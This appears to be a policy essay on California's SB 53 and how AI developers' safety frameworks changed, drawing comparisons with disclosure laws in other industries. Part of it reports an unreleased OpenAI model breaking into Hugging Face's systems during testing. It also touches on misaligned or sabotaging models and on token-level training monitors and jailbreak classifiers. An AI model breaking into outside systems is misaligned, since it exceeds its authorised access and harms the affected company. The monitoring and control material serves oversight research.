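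Companies therefore benefit from drafting privacy policies vaguely, as critics of SB 53 fear they will with safety frameworks, and many policies are vague. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than a million policies spanning two decades, found that policies had doubled in length and that the typical one had become a full school grade harder to read. Despite the added length, many did not mention common tracking technologies.

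Enforcement may not have caused this. There was no comparison group of American companies that were free to break their policies, and the policies would probably have grown anyway as websites collected more data and other countries passed stricter laws. Privacy policies also differ from safety frameworks in that they consist largely of permissions the company claims for itself, and broad permissions let it make money from data in ways it has not yet thought of. Vague safeguards give an AI developer flexibility too, but its framework is supposed to list things it will do, so a lack of real commitments is a little easier to spot.

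Readers may also be less easily misled by vague wording than by silence. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) showed people invented scenarios with more or less vague statements about how a company would use their information. The vaguer the statement, the less willing people were to share their data. This counts against the idea that a hedge reassures readers because it looks like an answer. But the participants were given a short statement and asked about it, whereas hardly anyone reads a real privacy policy, so a company loses few customers by hedging. Safety frameworks have even fewer readers, but a larger share of them are specialists who read closely.

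The FTC has also dealt with companies that change their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading programme, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, started renting it out, and then revised its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair in itself. Under that approach, a company may change its policy for the future, but customers who relied on the old promise remain protected by it. SB 53 has no clear counterpart. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that a model released under one version of a framework keeps that version's safeguards. A company could voluntarily add such a rule to its framework.

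The FTC's powers now go beyond holding companies to their word. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that typically lasts twenty years, and violating the order can lead to large penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. A company cannot rewrite an order as it can a privacy policy. The FTC also used its power over unfair practices to demand reasonable data security even from companies that had not promised it, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham. A 2018 California law added rights that do not depend on a company's policy, including a right to have personal information deleted.

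This history gives some support to the argument that disclosure can be a first step towards standards, but the standards can take a long time to follow. California's privacy policy requirement took effect fourteen years before the 2018 law, and by 2018 the FTC had been bringing cases for two decades. The FTC could also use a flexible ban on unfairness, whereas SB 53 gives the Attorney General no such power over a weak framework.

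### When liability for forecasts fell

If the critics are right, companies should promise less as the legal risk of promising rises, and more as it falls. In the 1990s, American companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast turned out wrong and the share price fell. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act protects forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the person suing cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. It does not protect statements about what has already happened.

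Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied whether high-technology companies, which had been frequent targets of these lawsuits, disclosed more after the act. In the first year, more of them issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of being sued. Lower liability is the most likely explanation for at least part of the increase, because it is hard to see why a change in the market would have affected those companies most. A market change could still have contributed, since the act covered all listed companies at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

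This is probably the best evidence from another industry for the mechanism behind dilution, because it shows companies making more statements about the future when mistakes carried less legal risk. However, a shareholder lawsuit can cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum fine. Companies were also free to publish no forecasts, whereas a large frontier developer has to cover all ten topics. If fear of liability affects frameworks, it will therefore lead to vaguer passages rather than missing ones.

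The reform also suggests a middle course. Congress kept companies liable for false statements of fact but gave them more room to be wrong about the future. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, since its good-faith exception covers misstatements but not broken promises. A legislator worried about dilution could extend the exception to broken promises that a company promptly reports. The drawbacks are that companies soon learn to recite standard warnings, and that a developer that could excuse any failure by reporting it would have less reason to avoid failing.

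### What safety frameworks share with the successes

The clearest improvements came where someone other than the company had decided what counted as good performance.

| What companies must publish | Who sets the standard | Who does the measuring | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water violations | Federal government | Suppliers, reporting to the state | About a third fewer health violations |
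| Mine safety records | Federal government | Federal inspectors | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
| Bypass death rates | State, by adjusting for illness | State | Fewer deaths among bypass patients, worse health among sicker heart patients |
| Modern slavery statements | Company | No one | About 40% of companies not complying in 2019 |
| Privacy policies | Mostly the company | FTC, in individual cases | Longer and harder to read; effect on conduct unclear |
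| AI safety frameworks under SB 53 | Company | Mostly the company | Too early to measure |

Readers' power to act on the disclosures seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Water customers had almost none, yet suppliers still improved. Heart patients could choose another hospital, which gave surgeons a reason to avoid difficult cases. Comparable figures helped investors in mining companies, but in heart surgery they could be manipulated. The water and mining laws avoided most of this manipulation because suppliers could not choose the contaminants in their customers' water and mine owners could not choose which of their mines the inspectors visited, although suppliers did have some control over their samples.

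A standard format would make frameworks easier to compare, but it would not give developers' risk ratings a common unit, which the water reports had. The EPA's *Basic Information* page on those reports explains that federal rules set a baseline so that every customer receives the same type and amount of basic information. That works because arsenic is measured in the same unit in every town.

The pollution-prevention plans are the main exception to this pattern. Factories with these plans set their own goals and still reduced their reported releases by more than other plants did. They also reported those releases every year in pounds, so managers and neighbours could see whether a plan was working. AI developers have no equivalent annual figure for catastrophic risk, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that their safeguards work.

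SB 53 requires developers to publish some results in the risk assessment summaries that accompany each new frontier model. Experience in other industries gives the most reason to expect an effect from this requirement. A developer that has to publish a bad test result may fix the problem first, as the water suppliers seem to have done, although developers, unlike the water suppliers, choose their own tests.

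## How companies' frameworks changed as the laws arrived

If legal duties make companies promise less, the wording of their frameworks should show it. Several leading developers have rewritten theirs since the start of 2025, and two organisations have graded the new versions. These cover more subjects, but several make weaker commitments on the hardest one, when to stop.

### What twelve frameworks promised in 2025

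SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that METR had compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

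A framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary treatment) on each criterion. Saying that the company "may" do something earned a lower score than saying that it "will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The scores are low partly because older industries have had decades to develop the practices SaferAI was looking for. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' passages on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. (The abstract still gives an earlier figure of 51.) Most companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already written.

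The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. Nine scored zero on how the company would discover dangers it had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on specifying how much risk is acceptable, because they relied on words like "severe" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

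Companies other than the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall with 24 percent, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The leading developers could copy the best passages from these companies' frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that these companies may write stronger commitments because, being further from the frontier, they face less pressure to carry them out. A company can easily promise to halt at a dangerous threshold if none of its models will come near it.

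SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, so a careful company that wrote little would score worse than a careless one that wrote a lot. It also checked whether a framework had thresholds, but not whether the company had set them low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. The scores are most useful as a baseline, because nearly all the frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect.

### Fuller documents and weaker pledges

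The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades companies on six subjects, one of which is their safety frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave letter grades in the subjects they knew best and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute took its list of framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so its assessment is not fully independent of SaferAI's.

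| Company | SaferAI score (2025) | Future of Life Institute framework grade (Summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
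| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the scorecard, although the report's text still lists it as C+. These overall grades also cover subjects such as military use and whistleblowing, so they are a poor guide to how the frameworks changed.

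Two of the institute's written findings are more informative. As compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published "fuller frameworks", but all except xAI had also "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous limit. One reviewer summed up the new attitude as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

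Both findings can be true. A company can add chapters on manipulation, incident reporting and internal use while making its promise to stop depend on what its rivals do. Counting topics would show an improvement, but a reader who cared mainly about whether the company would stop would see a decline. The panel probably included several such readers, and at least one member leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The frameworks' wording is better evidence of how they changed than the panel's disappointment is.

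### The words that changed

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and a thorough revision in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but that it would now consider releasing "high" risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

This was a smaller retreat than it sounds, because both versions let OpenAI release a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, as long as it thought the safeguards were good enough. The old framework rated a model with its safeguards in place, while the new one rates the model's underlying ability and then judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the old method of retesting the safeguarded model "flawed".

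Other changes did remove commitments. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the document's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and it gave safety drills a lower priority. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI had also promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk in the 2023 version. In the 2025 version, it says only that it will review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

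Under the revision, OpenAI also "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune described this as a willingness to release even a "critical risk" model once a competitor had done so. The text is narrower, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

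OpenAI also added a requirement for written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and a discussion of the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, called the treatment of this risk during internal use much better than before. But it objected that the document doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If a model reaches "Critical", the most dangerous level, the 2025 version still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

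**Google DeepMind.** Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, covers more than version 2.0 from that February. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation, models that work against their developers, and risks from internal use. But Stelling and colleagues found that many passages had become less exact:

- Version 2.0 said that the company's written case for a model's safety "will be updated" through further testing and changes in its understanding of threats. Version 3.0 says that it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
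- Version 2.0 illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".
- Version 2.0 had two thresholds for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks. Version 3.0 has one, without them.
- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review decisions. Version 3.0 mentions an "appropriate governance function".

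Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. The Future of Life Institute's panel thought that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned its earlier commitments to pause.

Some of the lost precision may have been false. Nobody could reliably measure whether AI had doubled the pace of research, and a company might reasonably delete a number it could not measure. But Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for the changes, as Stelling and colleagues note, so outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting its framework or weakening it.

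**xAI.** In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout. It dropped the testing commitment, saying only that it "may also provide" vetted outside testers with unredacted copies of its publications. In the draft, xAI also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but the final text reads "we may notify".

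The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, released in August, left the thresholds out. This is the most suspicious of these changes, although abandoning a draft is less serious than abandoning a policy already in force.

**Meta.** The evidence on Meta is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the threat modelling in Meta's updated framework, and the institute noted that Meta had added provisions on losing control of a model. But one reviewer objected that the document "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", leaves some thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment decisions. The panel also concluded that Meta had backed away from its pause commitments. Meta's earlier framework was already hard to trigger, because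 its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. The threshold would therefore not apply if a rival's model could do the same.

### Two documents for one company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to satisfy the law, and they continue to publish the first as company policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and that it includes levels of capability and a description of the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy rather than this framework because they judged the policy "more comprehensive". The judgement is brief and appears in a footnote, but it suggests that Anthropic promised less in the legally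 binding document than in the voluntary one.

OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that, under California's act, it "is our Frontier AI Framework". The table compares the two.

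| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, all weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
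| Safeguards | Different requirements at each threshold, with detailed examples | "Appropriate" measures, which OpenAI tailors to the model |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule about halting development |
| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions | No provision |
| Outside testing of safeguards | OpenAI "will work with third parties" if it thinks testing is warranted and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |

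The binding document is broader. It covers much smaller catastrophes, includes risks that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework, and describes how the company will identify and report safety incidents. It also lacks the clause about rivals, so a company bound by it could not use that excuse.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is much less demanding about what should follow a dangerous test result. Its "Tier 2" for biological weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's description of the High level almost word for word. The Preparedness Framework requires particular safeguards at that level, but the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify which safeguards Tier 2 requires.

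OpenAI still makes one fairly firm promise. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, it will not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company decides what is acceptable, so the Attorney General would find this hard to enforce unless OpenAI's records showed that staff thought the risk was too high and released the model anyway. The document also says that a model within acceptable levels "may be approved for continued development", which could imply that development of a model outside them must stop. But a court would have to infer that requirement from a sentence that only gives permission, while the voluntary framework states it outright.

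The Attorney General could argue that the two documents form a single framework. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the binding one refers readers to an appendix of the other for details of who makes decisions. But OpenAI has said plainly which document it regards as its framework under the act. The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of a third, longer document, the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI prepared under the European Code of Practice. The longer document may well contain firmer commitments, but it isn't public, so Californians cannot check OpenAI's conduct against it.

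The missing rule on halting development soon became important. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Around the same time, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and suspended about two weeks of other training.

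OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, that its most capable models produce during training. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

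These measures were expensive, and the Preparedness Framework called for the pause. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule, so the stricter commitment was in the document that OpenAI treats as voluntary. The company might have slowed down after the Hugging Face breach even without a framework, so it is hard to credit either document with the result. Still, the episode suggests that the binding document alone may not show how safely a company acts in practice.

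OpenAI is now rewriting the stricter document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite the same day, explaining that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet a Critical threshold. If SB 53's adherence duty does not cover the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can delete the rule about halting development without publishing the justification that the act requires for material changes.

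### Did the laws cause the weakening?

The dates count against a simple version of the critics' argument. OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI finished its framework in August, and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 days before he signed the bill. California law did not yet require any of these companies to follow its own framework.

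The companies could have been preparing for a law. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties on advanced models began in August 2025, the same month as xAI's final text. A company that expects a promise to become enforceable has good reason to remove it beforehand, especially since SB 53 would soon make companies explain such changes. One would therefore expect early weakening whether companies were anticipating the laws or the laws had nothing to do with it.

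The content of the changes reveals more about companies' motives than the timing does. A company worried about penalties would replace "will" with "may", remove numbers and avoid naming the committee that has to approve a decision. Google DeepMind and xAI did all or some of these things. A company worried about competitors would want to be able to relax its safeguards when they relax theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added passages of that sort, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already had one. Fear of the Attorney General does not explain why a company would tie its safeguards to a rival's behaviour, since promising less in all circumstances would reduce its legal risk just as well.

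Anthropic's two documents allow a slightly better test. If the threat of penalties had been making the company cautious about what it wrote, having a separate document for the law should have made it feel freer to make bold promises in the voluntary one. Instead, in February 2026, two months after the compliance framework appeared, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Other legal worries could still have played a part, because the ban on misleading statements covers both documents and a victim's lawyer could quote either. But SB 53's duty to follow a framework is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic weakened a document it had placed outside that duty.

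Faster progress in AI would have made these promises harder to keep under any legal system. A pledge to stop at a dangerous threshold requires nothing of a company while its models are far below that threshold. xAI dropped its draft thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them in cyber tests, and OpenAI began its rewrite as Astra approached the Critical level. Both companies changed course when the promise was about to constrain them, which is when one would expect a company to reconsider even an unenforceable promise.

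Strict legal standards also became less likely after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and New York later dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models. Companies had written ambitious frameworks partly to show that they did not need such standards. As the threat receded, they had less to gain from making ambitious promises, whether or not anyone could enforce them.

Companies that the laws do not cover provide only a very rough comparison. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver probably all fall outside SB 53, because of either their revenue or the computing power behind their models. Only Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring the documents. The lack of change at the four companies gives the critics little support, because OpenAI and Meta did not change their frameworks in that period either. The four also have few models that might force them to keep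 a burdensome promise, so their frameworks could have stayed the same for reasons unrelated to the law.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no published framework by June 2026. Mistral is based in the European Union, where the AI Act regulates advanced models but imposes no general duty to publish. The five large American developers, by contrast, had all published frameworks before California's publication duty began, so that law, SB 53, can at most have kept those documents online and up to date.

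The laws' influence is easiest to see in what the new documents cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, when it could choose which risks to include. Thirteen months later, the document it wrote for regulators listed harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks. The European rules treat manipulation as a systemic risk, which is the most likely reason OpenAI brought the subject back only in that document.

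The passage gives little detail. OpenAI sets capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. But the law has made OpenAI write about manipulation without requiring it to define an unacceptable level of risk.

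## What public commitments did inside Anthropic, and why it loosened them

Holden Karnofsky published a long account of how Anthropic's public commitments changed its employees' work, which a framework's wording does not show. It appeared on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky had developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and led the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause.

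He was therefore defending his own work and his employer's decision. But he also blamed himself for parts of the old approach and described pressures that companies usually don't disclose. Those passages are more believable than the ones that simply praise the new policy.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Anthropic's old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its newest models would give little help to a novice trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. One requirement was that the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developer has tried to block.

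Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this resistance without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks. Inventing the classifiers was the smaller part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless questions that the classifiers blocked, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and get the same protections onto other companies' platforms. These people had different managers, priorities, and views about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.

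Anthropic (2026) also counted the classifiers as a success for the old policy in its announcement of version 3.0. Neither account can show what the company would have done without that policy, and Karnofsky is not sure the result was worth all the effort.

He also mentions a smaller effect, more directly tied to publication. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have discussed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Supporters of SB 53 hope its duty to justify changes will work the same way. At Anthropic this seems to have worked without the threat of a legal penalty, although the report described safeguards already in use, which are easier to commit to than safeguards for future models.

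### Security for model weights

Karnofsky is less sure that the policy improved information security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, staff concentrated on a few measures that looked especially promising, mainly a limit on how fast data could leave Anthropic's network. Because a model's weights are such large files, this limit makes them harder to steal. Anthropic also expanded its security work more aggressively, which he counts as a benefit. But he worries that the impressive measures drew effort away from many small, dull fixes that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

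Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier goal in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limit on outgoing data.

Anthropic settled the question in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Its stated reason, in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but when a company narrows a requirement just as it takes effect, outsiders have little way of telling whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

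### The pressure to stay below a threshold

According to the dilution argument, a company that finds a promise burdensome will replace it with a weaker one. Karnofsky describes how the company could instead leave the wording unchanged and decide that its model has not reached the threshold.

The old policy had higher thresholds for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Staff generally understood that such models would need protection against government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar.

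Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good because competitors would carry on. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. His testimony is good evidence that a commitment that could badly damage a company puts pressure on the people who assess risk, but not that they reached a false conclusion.

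This pressure is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's often was. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

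Judging whether a model could automate research was also difficult. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that reaching this threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, which covered much of what that case would have required.

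Anthropic had reported a milder distortion before Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. The first version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months. When the company revised the policy in October 2024, it said this schedule had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and extended the interval to six months. The rigid schedule had affected the quality of the tests even though nobody had much to gain from a particular result.

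### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concludes that a public target is most useful when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was hard, but people could see how to work towards it. For the levels above ASL-3, staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the thresholds were not reached. Similarly, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. He also thinks a company should choose a target it is unlikely to regret, because the people working on it could otherwise be reducing some other risk.

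This is sensible advice about managing a company, but it abandons an important feature of the old policy. Anthropic used to start from the danger and work out which safeguards would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to build them. Under Karnofsky's rule, it starts from what its staff can do. Their best effort may not be enough to make a dangerous model safe, and the rule does not cover whether to release the model in that case. Karnofsky accepts this limit. He does not think any voluntary policy can keep the risks low, and he says doing so would take regulation.

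### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0. It also split the old requirements into plans it will follow whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

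| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | No general promise; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by states | A higher security standard for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
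| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Left out, without explanation |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

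The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the argument's limitations.

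Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover two fairly unlikely situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it cannot yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has. Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless, which is where the old promise to pause was most needed.

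Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it. It later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200. That version, 3.4, was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

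The threshold for automating AI research needed the most revision. Anthropic now treats it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. For example, if developers normally tripled both their computing power and their efficiency in using it each year, they would improve 9-fold a year. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if only AI tools are keeping it from slowing much further. Anthropic's reason was that a steady trend may not lead to runaway acceleration. The revision still shows how much a threshold can depend on details that its drafters settle only as their models approach it.

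### Whether the new targets are strong enough

Karnofsky thinks the old policy got results mainly because everyone knew leadership supported its goals. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to provide much of the same motivation under the Roadmap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He worries that a company that never has to stop will invest too little in precautions, because missing a goal will not look bad enough.

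The first results favour Karnofsky slightly. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October, almost three months early, it met a harder goal, which was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. It had expressed only moderate confidence that it could. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. It also hasn't yet had to choose publicly between a Roadmap goal and a valuable release, which is when the lack of a stronger penalty would show.

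### Trust, imitation and self-grading

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep a promise it no longer intended to honour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, sets out three choices. Anthropic could keep the promise, pause when the time came and fall behind. It could keep the promise but later use the exception for careless rivals, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. Williams and Freund preferred the third, and Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change in advance was better than breaking the promise later.

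He still thought Anthropic should face consequences for it. He quotes the forum commenter Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments' apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation.

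Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this. He said the early commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements about it, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but points out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

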